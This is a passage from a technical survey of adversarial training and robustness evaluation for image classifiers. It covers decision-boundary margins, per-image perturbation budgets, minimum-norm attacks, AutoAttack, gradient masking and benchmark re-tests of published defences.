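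Budgets above the margin are common in practice. Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 labelled 85.1% of clean test images correctly, but only 46.5% after an attack with the same budget. So for at least 38.7% of the test images, the finished network gave the correct label but the margin was no larger than the budget. (The share is probably lower among the training images, which the network has had a chance to fit.)

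### Margins near zero, and a collapse

Ding and colleagues estimated the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images after every epoch, using 1,000 steps of DDN, a minimum-norm attack. They compared a network trained at a fixed budget of 2.5 with one trained by MMA (d_max = 3), which looks for each image's own boundary point. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in the fixed-budget network, compared with 20.4% in the MMA network. However, some margins in the fixed-budget network had grown beyond 2.5.

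One would expect this pattern if training reliably protects images that already have large margins and does less for the rest. But the comparison favours MMA. A budget of 2.5 is five times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so far more images than usual will have had margins below it. The 37.8% would also include any misclassified images, whose margin is zero, and large budgets tend to produce more of them. DDN gives only upper bounds on margins, so the true shares could be higher in both networks.

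Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 failed. The network's accuracy was 10.9% on clean images and between 8.7% and 10.6% under attack at all eight test budgets, about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label.

Ding and colleagues then trained another network with a budget that rose linearly from 0 to 24/255 over 50 epochs, so that it would be more likely to stay below the margins early on. This time training worked, and the network reached 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. The gradual rise made little difference when the final budget was 8/255 or 16/255, where a constant budget had also worked.

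The theorem gave reason to expect this, but it cannot fully explain it. Margins start near zero, so most are also below a budget of 8/255 when training begins, yet training at 8/255 succeeds. The theorem shows that margins can shrink under a large budget, but not how large the budget must be before training collapses.

### Boundary speed

An image's margin can also shrink because an update serves other images in the batch at its expense. Xu and colleagues set out to measure how often margins shrink. They treated training as a continuous movement of the parameters θ and defined the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin R changes:

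speed = dR/dt = ∇θ R · θ′(t)

Here θ′(t) is the rate and direction in which training changes the parameters, and ∇θ R is the exact gradient of the margin, derived in the previous section. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

Xu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in two partly trained networks of the same 18-layer design. One had reached 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy through ordinary training, and the other had reached 75% and 42% through adversarial training. They avoided batch normalisation, a common component, because it works differently in training and testing and so would change the decision boundary between the two. They ran a single adversarial training update at 8/255 on each network, using one batch, and computed the margin and the speed for the correctly classified images in that batch.

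The boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though perturbed copies of these same images had produced the update.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the adversarial training update with one from DyART, their method that prioritizes small margins. In the ordinarily trained network, most images had margins below 4/255, and DyART reduced the share of these with shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3%. In the adversarially trained network, it also reduced this share in each of the three groups with the smallest margins.

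The experiment is a clean comparison of two training directions because both methods started from the same parameters, images and margins, and only the updates differed. But it cannot show how large the margins are after thousands of updates, since a margin that shrinks in one step may recover in the next. Counting the shrinking margins also treats a tiny decrease the same as a large one. The speed is an instantaneous rate, whereas a real update has a finite length, and the nearest boundary point may jump to a different place during the update. Xu and colleagues also left out the images whose boundary points failed their quality checks.

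The experiment also does not separate the two possible causes. All the images in the 28.8% and 29.4% had margins below the training budget, so by Ding and colleagues' theorem their margins could have shrunk even if each image had been alone in its batch. Running the update on one image at a time would help to separate the causes. The 15.3% that remained under DyART suggests that conflict between images is at least partly responsible, because DyART's loss for a single image directly rewards a larger margin. DyART's separate loss on clean images and its approximate boundary points could also explain some of the 15.3%.

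### Linear classifiers

Theoretical results are more favourable to adversarial training when the classifier is linear. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied two classes that a linear boundary through the origin can separate without error. Let γ be the largest possible ℓ2 distance between such a boundary and its nearest training example, and let the perturbation budget α be less than γ. The worst perturbation moves an example a distance α straight towards the boundary. This lowers the correct class's score by α‖w‖, where w is the weight vector, so training doesn't need to search for the worst perturbation.

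Their simplest case is a variant of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. It goes through the data and changes the weights only when it meets a point with a margin of α or less. Suppose that no data point is further than 1 from the origin, and let w* be the best possible weight vector, scaled to length 1. Each change raises w·w* by at least γ − α, and raises the squared length of w by at most (1 + α)². After T changes, w·w* is therefore at least T(γ − α), while the length of w is at most √T(1 + α). Since w·w* cannot exceed the length of w,

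T ≤ [ (1 + α) / (γ − α) ]²

Once the changes stop, every point has a margin of at least α. With γ = 1, there are at most 9 changes for a budget of 0.5 and 361 for a budget of 0.9.

Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained by gradient descent. The number of steps needed to reach a margin of α grows as a polynomial in 1/(γ − α) with adversarial training, where γ is the best possible margin, but can grow exponentially without it. Their example has a single data point at (1, 0), for which γ is 1. If the weights start at (0, 10) and the step size is 1, ordinary gradient descent changes only the first weight, and ever more slowly, so it needs roughly 900 million steps to reach a margin of 0.9. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.9 also shrinks the second weight and reaches that margin in 13 steps.

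The margin in this example starts at zero, far below the budget, so a budget above the margin need not do harm. It matters more whether any classifier can achieve a margin as large as the budget, and none can when the budget is 1.2. The attacker then succeeds against every non-zero weight vector, and the worst-case loss is lowest when both weights are zero and the classifier gives every input the same score. The collapse at 24/255 looks similar, but this is only an analogy. Charles and colleagues assume a budget below γ and leave data that are not linearly separable as an open problem.

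Little of the guarantee carries over to deep networks. Their loss is not convex in the parameters, the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, and γ is unknown. Many training images can also end up with margins far below the budget, as the 37.8% with margins below 0.05 did. The comparison with ordinary training roughly carries over, since Xu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had no robust accuracy at 8/255 and their adversarially trained one had 42%.

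The distance from an image to a deep network's decision boundary also varies greatly with direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured this by restricting the DeepFool attack to narrow bands of spatial frequency. Low frequencies correspond to broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine texture. In an ordinary ImageNet network, the boundary was much closer in the low-frequency directions. Adversarial training increased the distance most in the high-frequency directions, where it was already much larger than the perturbations used in training. The margin is the shortest distance over all directions, so the extra distance in directions where the boundary was already far away seems not to enlarge it.

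### The smallest margin and the average margin

Charles and colleagues' guarantee concerns the smallest margin in the dataset. Training that raises the smallest margin can lower the average margin, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) reports this effect for ordinary training. The paper starts from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that covers the smallest margin but not the average. Under this theorem, gradient descent with a standard loss converges to the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible, on almost any two-class dataset that a linear boundary can separate.

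Wu and Yu trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The model makes no training errors on this task, and its margins have an exact formula. The smallest margin rose towards its maximum, but the average margin, on both training and test images, fell steeply in the early epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero. In effect, training moved the boundary away from the few nearest images and closer to most of the others.

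The two strips of points in the previous section are an example of this. The tilted line has a larger average margin than the vertical line but a smaller minimum margin.

Wu and Yu saw the same opposite trends in six classifiers, including small neural networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their evidence is weaker. They estimated each margin by dividing the logit gap by the steepest slope found at random points near the image, which overestimates the margin if those points miss the steepest place. Their smallest margin is also negative if the classifier makes any mistakes, so a rise may only mean that the worst mistake has become less severe. They observed the conflict in real data but do not claim that it always occurs, and they note that it disappears on suitably symmetric datasets.

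Adversarial training with a fixed budget ε trains the network to have a low loss at distance ε. It doesn't directly optimise the smallest margin or the average, and the resulting spread of margins depends on the network and the data. In Ding and colleagues' histograms, the fixed-budget network had many margins near zero, even though others exceeded 2.5.

### A budget for each image

If the problem is that a common budget exceeds some images' margins, one remedy is to give each image its own budget, as MMA does. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), by Balaji and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. After about ten epochs with a common budget, the method stores a budget for each image and adjusts it by a small fixed amount on each pass, depending on whether the attack succeeded. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the aim as finding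 the largest budget within which the label stays the same. The survey also covers Customized Adversarial Training, which makes the target label less certain as an image's budget grows.

These methods keep the perturbed copies near the decision boundary. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) instead allows much larger perturbations for images that are already robust. It sets these limits with a fixed formula rather than a search, which adds no computational overhead.

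Using a common budget is still normal. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 8/255 in its main ℓ∞ experiments, and *SORA* (2026), a method for faster adversarial training, uses the same budget on most of its datasets because earlier work did.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of individual budgets in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They used training with a single attack step per image, which takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network stays robust to the training attack but suddenly loses its robustness to others. They sorted each batch of CIFAR-10 images by the probability the network gave the correct label, divided it into 32 groups, and changed the budget of one group at a time. Lowering the budget of the least confident group from 8/255 to 4/255 raised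 clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Raising the budget for low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting, whereas training tolerated larger perturbations of high-confidence images.

That agrees with Ding and colleagues' theorem if low confidence goes with a small margin. This link is plausible but not guaranteed, because a network can change its confidence without moving its decision boundary.

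Zhao and colleagues turned the finding into a rule with budgets from 4/255 to 12/255. In a batch of 128 with their settings, roughly the eight images on which the network is least confident get 4/255, the eight on which it is most confident get 12/255, and nearly all the others keep 8/255. They combined the rule with changes to the target labels and an extra term that smooths the network's outputs.

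The full method kept 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 56.4% for TDAT, the earlier method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, a stronger and standardised set of attacks, the two scored 48.08% and 48.06%. Removing only the budget rule lowered clean accuracy by about one point, while PGD accuracy fell by 0.9 points in one set of results and rose by 0.1 in the other. Individual budgets may well help clean accuracy and keep single-step training stable, but these results give little reason to think they enlarge the margins.

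## How is the smallest perturbation measured, and when does the measurement mislead?

Zhao and colleagues' network scored about 12 points higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack at the same budget. Its margins were the same in both tests, so PGD must have missed a working perturbation for at least about 12% of the images. An attack's result depends on how well it searches for perturbations as well as on the network.

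### How minimum-norm attacks search

PGD can easily project a point back into the allowed region, but a minimum-norm attack has no formula for the nearest point with a different label. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, DDN and FAB each handle this differently.

DeepFool repeatedly steps to a linear estimate of the boundary until the label changes. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that nothing in this procedure draws the search back towards the original image, so the perturbation it finds is usually larger than necessary. DeepFool also computes each step as if pixels could take any value, then clips them to the range from 0 to 1.

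Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the constraint into a penalty. Their ℓ2 attack picks a wrong class and minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the chosen class's logit falls short of the highest other logit, or zero if the chosen class is already on top. The constant c sets the balance between a short perturbation and a wrong label. Suppose the shortfall at distance t is 1 − 2t, so that the boundary is at 0.5. With c = 0.3, the sum is lowest at t = 0.3 and the label doesn't change. Any c of 0.5 or more puts the minimum exactly on the boundary. In a real network, though, a large c makes the early steps rush towards the wrong class by the easiest route, with little regard for distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values by binary search with up to 10,000 gradient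 steps for each. To keep pixels in range, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjust w, which can take any value.

Searching over c takes a lot of computation, and the best value varies widely. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST. The paper's attack, DDN, has no penalty. It keeps a current radius and takes a gradient step of fixed length, whatever the size of the gradient. It then moves the result onto a sphere of that radius around the original image. The radius shrinks by 5% if the previous point was misclassified and grows by 5% otherwise. Once the direction settles, the point moves back and forth across the decision boundary. Each shrink-and-grow pair multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, which gives a finer search than the 5%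 steps alone.

On MNIST, the DDN attack used 100 gradient computations per image and found perturbations whose mean length was within 5% of the mean for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used about 54,000. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours.

FAB also uses a linear estimate of the boundary, but corrects DeepFool's drift. Suppose the original image is the point (0, 0), the search has reached (0.8, 0.6), and the estimated boundary is the vertical line at 1. DeepFool would step to (1, 0.6), which is 1.17 from the original. FAB also finds the point on the line closest to the original image, (1, 0), and lands a tenth of the way from (1, 0.6) to that point, at (1, 0.54). This example leaves out a small overshoot that helps the search cross the boundary. After crossing, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original image, to (0.9,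 0.486), and makes a new estimate. The next landing point is about (1, 0.44), so the search moves along the boundary towards the nearest point. FAB takes the pixel limits into account when it projects, and it can restart from random points near the image.

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD and several specialised attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five perturbation budgets each. For ℓ2 perturbations, the robust accuracy measured with FAB was never more than 1.6 percentage points above the lowest found by any of the attacks, while the figure for PGD was up to 64.8 points above it. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the largest gaps were 17.1 points for FAB and 10.7 for PGD, so neither attack is safe to use alone.

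### The same networks under different attacks

Rony and colleagues attacked several networks with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations. The last column gives the mean length of the shortest perturbation found for each image.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Shortest per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
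| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 4.96 | 2.08 | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, Rony and colleagues | 3.94 | 2.52 | 2.49 | 2.45 |

DeepFool makes the undefended CIFAR-10 network look about four times as robust as the other attacks do. On MNIST it ranks two networks in the wrong order, giving Mądry and colleagues' network a larger mean margin than the one Rony and colleagues trained on DDN perturbations. Both other attacks give Rony and colleagues' network the larger margin. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against ℓ∞ perturbations, so this ℓ2 comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, other attacks also find smaller perturbations than DDN for some images, so averaging the smallest perturbation found for each image gives a mean 8% below DDN's.

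A minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every budget ε from a single run, by counting the images whose shortest known perturbation is longer than ε. PGD has to run again for each budget. To cover five budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 restarts, PGD took about 31,900 seconds and FAB about 12,100. But minimum-norm attacks return points on or just past the decision boundary, so they are a poor choice for networks with random components, where a slight variation in the output can undo the change of label. A fixed-budget attack can use its whole budget to move well past the boundary.

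### AutoAttack's four parts

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, uses it to re-test published defences, and proposes it as a minimum test for new ones. All of AutoAttack's settings are fixed in advance, so it does not have to be tuned to each network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

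| Part | How it searches | What it aims at | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | gradient steps within the budget | any wrong class | networks with very large logits |
| APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss | gradient steps within the budget | nine wrong classes, one at a time | networks whose outputs jump |
| FAB | gradient steps towards the nearest boundary | nine wrong classes, one at a time | networks whose outputs jump |
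| Square Attack | random changes within the budget, no gradients | any wrong class | networks that need a longer search |

APGD is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. Each gradient-based run takes 100 iterations. Square Attack alters random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the network's outputs closer to a mistake. It is limited to 5,000 tries.

The four attacks fail on different networks. For each network, Croce and Hein compared the robust accuracy under each attack with the lowest that any single attack reached. The largest gap was under 12 percentage points for APGD with the DLR loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack did best on all nine MNIST networks but was usually far behind on CIFAR-10.

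Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can help when a network's gradients are a poor guide to the decision boundary. This is the case for a network by Xiao and colleagues, because its outputs change in jumps. FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%. The two APGD attacks lowered accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. With 10,000 tries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

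### Step size and number of steps

PGD with a fixed step size can miss an adversarial example because the step is too long or too short. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, its label changes only for shifts between 0.22 and 0.28, and the loss peaks at 0.25. With a budget of 0.3 and a step of 0.2, PGD starting at 0 moves to 0.2, then to 0.3 (cut back from 0.4), and then alternates between 0.1 and 0.3. With a step of 0.01 and ten iterations, it gets no further than 0.1. In both cases the image looks robust at a budget of 0.3, although its margin is 0.22.

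Running PGD for more iterations doesn't help when the step size is too large. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and that extremely small steps did not give better results.

APGD starts with a step of twice the budget, which lets it explore, and shortens the step when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. In the one-pixel example, a restart at 0.2 with a step of 0.05 reaches 0.25 and changes the label.

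On average, APGD is modestly stronger than PGD. Over 43 networks defended against ℓ∞ perturbations, the best of six PGD variants gave a mean robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, and APGD gave 54.00% with the same loss. Changing APGD's loss to DLR had a much larger effect, lowering mean robust accuracy to 48.53%.

Too few steps can matter more when an attack has a penalty weight to tune. Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini–Wagner attack to 100 iterations on an undefended ImageNet network. Its perturbations had a mean length of 0.99 with a single value of the weight, c, and 1.58 with four values of 25 iterations each, compared with 0.47 for the full search. Using only the four-value version would have given an estimate of the mean margin more than three times the length that the same attack could reach.

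### A saturated loss

Cross-entropy can also leave an attack with no direction to follow. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇(cross-entropy) = the sum over rival classes i of p_i × (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

where z_i is the logit of class i, p_i the probability that the network assigns to it, and y the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every p_i in the sum is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

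Now multiply all the logits by a positive constant k. As with the linear classifier, every label and every margin stays the same. With a single rival class, the gradient becomes

k × (∇z_i − ∇z_y) / (1 + exp(k × logit gap))

The factor multiplying ∇z_i − ∇z_y shrinks quickly as k grows, because the exponential in its denominator grows far faster than the k in front. For a logit gap of 5, the factor is about 0.007 when k is 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ when k is 10. When k is 100, it is about 10⁻²¹⁵, which the usual single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. An ℓ∞ attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry still works when the entries are tiny, but if an entry is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the attack doesn't change that pixel.

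This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial perturbations exist. It can occur unintentionally. Once a network classifies an image correctly, larger logits lower the cross-entropy further, so ordinary training tends to increase them.

The DLR loss removes the scale by dividing one difference of logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − highest rival logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

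Multiplying every logit by k multiplies the loss's numerator and denominator by k, so the loss doesn't change. For example, if the first class is correct, logits of 10, 5 and 2 give a loss of −5/8, and logits of 1,000, 500 and 200 give −500/800, which is the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss becomes positive when the classifier predicts the wrong class, so an attack tries to raise it.

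The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would make the loss equal to −1 for every correctly classified image, again leaving no gradient. The version that aims at a chosen class replaces the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth, because otherwise the loss would equal −1 whenever the chosen class ranked third.

An attack can also use the logit gap itself as the loss. This avoids the exponential but still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein found it about as good as DLR on average but up to 21 points worse on individual networks. FAB divides the logit gap by the size of the gap's gradient, so the scale factor k cancels, as it does in DLR.

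A CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon et al., 2019) shows how much a single attack can overestimate robustness. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031, about 8/255, APGD with cross-entropy only reduced accuracy to 79.67%, which made the network look almost immune. Accuracy was 41.16% under APGD with the DLR loss, 40.73% under FAB and 47.99% under Square Attack. The four attacks combined reduced it to 40.22%.

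In a separate test on 1,000 images, Croce and Hein confirmed that the scale of the logits caused the attack to fail. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and brought plain PGD much closer to the true robustness. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had not relied on the failing attack. An evaluation with cross-entropy alone would have produced the 79.67% figure.

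A poor step size also inflates the measured robustness of a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. Croce and Hein attacked it at 8/255 while testing FAB. PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy, whether the steps were a tenth or half of the budget. After they divided the logits by a million, robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with the shorter step and 2.5% with the longer one. FAB left 0.3% on the original network with no adjustment.

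### The wrong rival class

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so its search tends to move toward whichever wrong class looks easiest to reach at the start, which may not be the class with the nearest boundary.

Suppose again that an image has one pixel. Raising it by t changes the logit gap to class A to 1 − t, so A's boundary is 1 away. Lowering it by t changes the gap to class B to 6 − 20t, so B's boundary is only 0.3 away. At the original image, B's probability is only e⁻⁵ times A's, so the cross-entropy gradient points towards A even though B's gap changes 20 times as fast. With a budget of 0.5, PGD raises the pixel to the limit and fails. An attack aimed at B lowers the pixel and succeeds at 0.3.

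Carlini and Wagner noted that an untargeted search takes less computation than targeting every wrong class and keeping the closest result, but is often less accurate. AutoAttack compromises by aiming its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of APGD with the DLR loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. For Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with MMA in ℓ∞, robust accuracy fell from 50.26% to 41.74%, and the largest drop for any network was 12.48 points. The targeted attack used nine target classes and the untargeted one used five random starts, so the extra runs may explain part of the gain. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually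 better.

### How close does an attack come to the best known result?

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients. For each image they kept the shortest perturbation that any attack had found. These perturbations give a best-known curve of robust accuracy against budget, which reaches zero at some budget ε0. They then scored each attack by

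optimality = (clean accuracy × ε0 − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε0 − area under the best-known curve)

with both areas measured up to ε0. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known result on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing up to ε0.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly. Attack P finds perturbations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and attack Q finds 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest perturbations found for each image are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so ε0 is 0.6 and the best-known area is their mean, 0.4. P's area up to 0.6 is 0.433, so its score is (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4), or 83%. Q's area is 0.467, so its score is 67%.

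One very robust image can inflate an attack's score. If a fourth image needs a perturbation of 5 and P finds a perturbation of that size, ε0 rises to 5 and P's score rises from 83% to 97%, although P is no better on the first three images. A score of 99% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are typically within 1% of the best.

On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD had the highest score in ℓ2, both at 92.9%, and APGD with target classes had the highest in ℓ∞, at 97.6%. Cinà and colleagues could include fixed-budget attacks such as APGD because they searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded. One library's implementation of DeepFool scored 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞. No attack reached 100% in any norm.

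Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26% because it started from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, a version of APGD that used the DLR loss scored 97%, while a weaker one that used cross-entropy scored 39.1%. Readers therefore can't judge how strong a test was from the attack's name alone.

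### Attack frontiers

If different attacks succeed on different images, an evaluator with limited computing time has to decide how to divide it among them. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, did this greedily for a single fixed budget. They started with an empty set and repeatedly added the combination of attack and number of iterations that succeeded on the most additional images per extra iteration.

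The more images a set of attacks has already broken, the less another attack adds. Because of these diminishing returns, the set is guaranteed to break at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible set could break in the same total number of iterations, on the network and images used to build it. Liu and colleagues built one set for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 network, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences. In 29 cases, the sets found a lower robust accuracy than the lowest previously known.

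In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended the approach to the whole curve. They began with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. They ran these with random restarts and, separately, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They then took the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier. It is AttackBench's best-known curve for this pool.

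Running the whole pool on every new network would take a lot of compute, so a greedy procedure selects smaller sets of attacks. At each step it adds the attack that raises the average optimality score most per extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. For example, it would add an attack that gains 2 points for 400 queries before one that gains 3 points for 1,000. The procedure produces three sets, which use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger set extends the smaller one.

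Scionis and colleagues built the sets on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The 12,000-query set scored at least as high as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison may favour their sets a little, because the pool that defines a perfect score contains the sets' own attacks but not AutoAttack's. They also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten budgets.

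At the standard budgets in ℓ2, even the 4,000-query set gave robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack's, or lower, on all 13 networks. With 12,000 queries it was 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average, and for one ImageNet network it fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, the 12,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 networks, and AutoAttack's robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack uses fewer queries when it succeeds sooner, and in ℓ∞ it averaged between 192 and 6,691 per image, depending on the network. For the usual ℓ∞ test at 8/255 or 4/255, the two larger sets therefore use more queries than AutoAttack without giving lower robust accuracy on average. The 4,000-query set used fewer queries than AutoAttack on ten of the 13 networks, but its robust accuracy was about 0.3 points higher on average. The new sets are more useful than AutoAttack in ℓ2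 and for measuring the whole curve.

The frontier is the shortest perturbation that the attacks in the pool found, so it remains an upper bound on the margin, and adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't fairly test defences that mask gradients. On a network like Xiao and colleagues', the frontier could lie far above the true margins even if every attack in the pool scored well when compared with it.

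### Rankings of defences

Scionis and colleagues also define a defence frontier, built from the largest margin measured for each image across all the defended networks in the comparison. A network's Defence Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. Since the area under a curve is the mean margin, the index is the network's mean measured margin divided by the mean of those largest margins.

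Such an index avoids the need to choose a budget, and that choice can change a ranking considerably. When Scionis and colleagues ranked networks by AutoAttack at ten budgets, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in ℓ∞, in addition to the 17 CIFAR-10 networks that moved at least five places in ℓ2. Some of these moves may mean little, since at very large budgets all the accuracies are close to zero and a few images can change the order.

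Other disagreements between ranking by index and ranking by accuracy at a single budget reflect real differences in how the measured margins are distributed. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues kept 70.3% accuracy, while one by Maini and colleagues kept 58.9%. The Maini network still had a slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%, because it was more accurate at larger budgets. In ℓ∞, a network by Gowal and colleagues ranked first by index but third by accuracy at 8/255, with 66.7% against the leader's 67.9%. The same network ranked 16th of 20 by index in ℓ2.

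The index doesn't establish which network is better, because a few very robust images can raise it, as they can any mean margin. It also depends on which attacks and networks are in the comparison. It is calculated from the measured margins without checking whether smaller adversarial perturbations exist, so a network whose masked gradients cause the attacks in the pool to fail would receive a high index.

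Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with the 4,000-query set first to save time. If its curve already lies below an established defence's 12,000-query curve, they would reject the new defence at once, because further queries can only lower its curve. They illustrate this with Maini and colleagues' network, whose 4,000-query curve in ℓ∞ lies entirely below Gowal and colleagues' 12,000-query curve. The rule is sound for ranking networks by this set of attacks, but it does not prove that the rejected network has the smaller margins. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a new attack could lower it further. Ruling that out would require a lower bound for the established defence, such as a certificate.

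## Which reported gains survived stronger attacks?

In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published networks that always give the same output for the same image. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. The exception, a network by Qin and colleagues, scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%. Its developers had already attacked it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

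A stronger attack also lowers the baseline's accuracy, so a network can score below its published figure and still keep its gain. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with ordinary adversarial training, fell from 47.04% to 44.04% at 8/255 in ℓ∞. In the main results at that budget, 16 other networks had published figures above 47.04%. Nine of them stayed above 44.04% under AutoAttack, and seven fell below it, losing their claimed improvement over ordinary adversarial training. The best of the nine, which was trained with extra images, reached 59.53%.

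AutoAttack reduced the two highest published robust accuracies from 68.7% to 36.45%, for a network by Zhang and Xu, and from 66.9% to 26.93%, for one by Wang and Zhang. Zhang and Xu's network kept 71.40% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, which is more than the published figure, but only 37.54% under APGD aimed at one wrong class at a time. AutoAttack also lowered the robust accuracy of a network by Pang and colleagues from a published 31.4% to zero.

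Croce and Hein also tested networks with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step to smooth out the randomness. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points. The result for one network, by Grathwohl and colleagues, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

Not every network with a large drop is broken. Pang and colleagues' network is, because it has no robustness left at this budget. Zhang and Xu's network is still robust to AutoAttack on more than a third of the test images, which an undefended network would not be, but ordinary adversarial training does better. Most of the other networks lost a few points, and whether they still show any gain depends on how they compare with the baseline.

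### MMA in ℓ∞ and ℓ2

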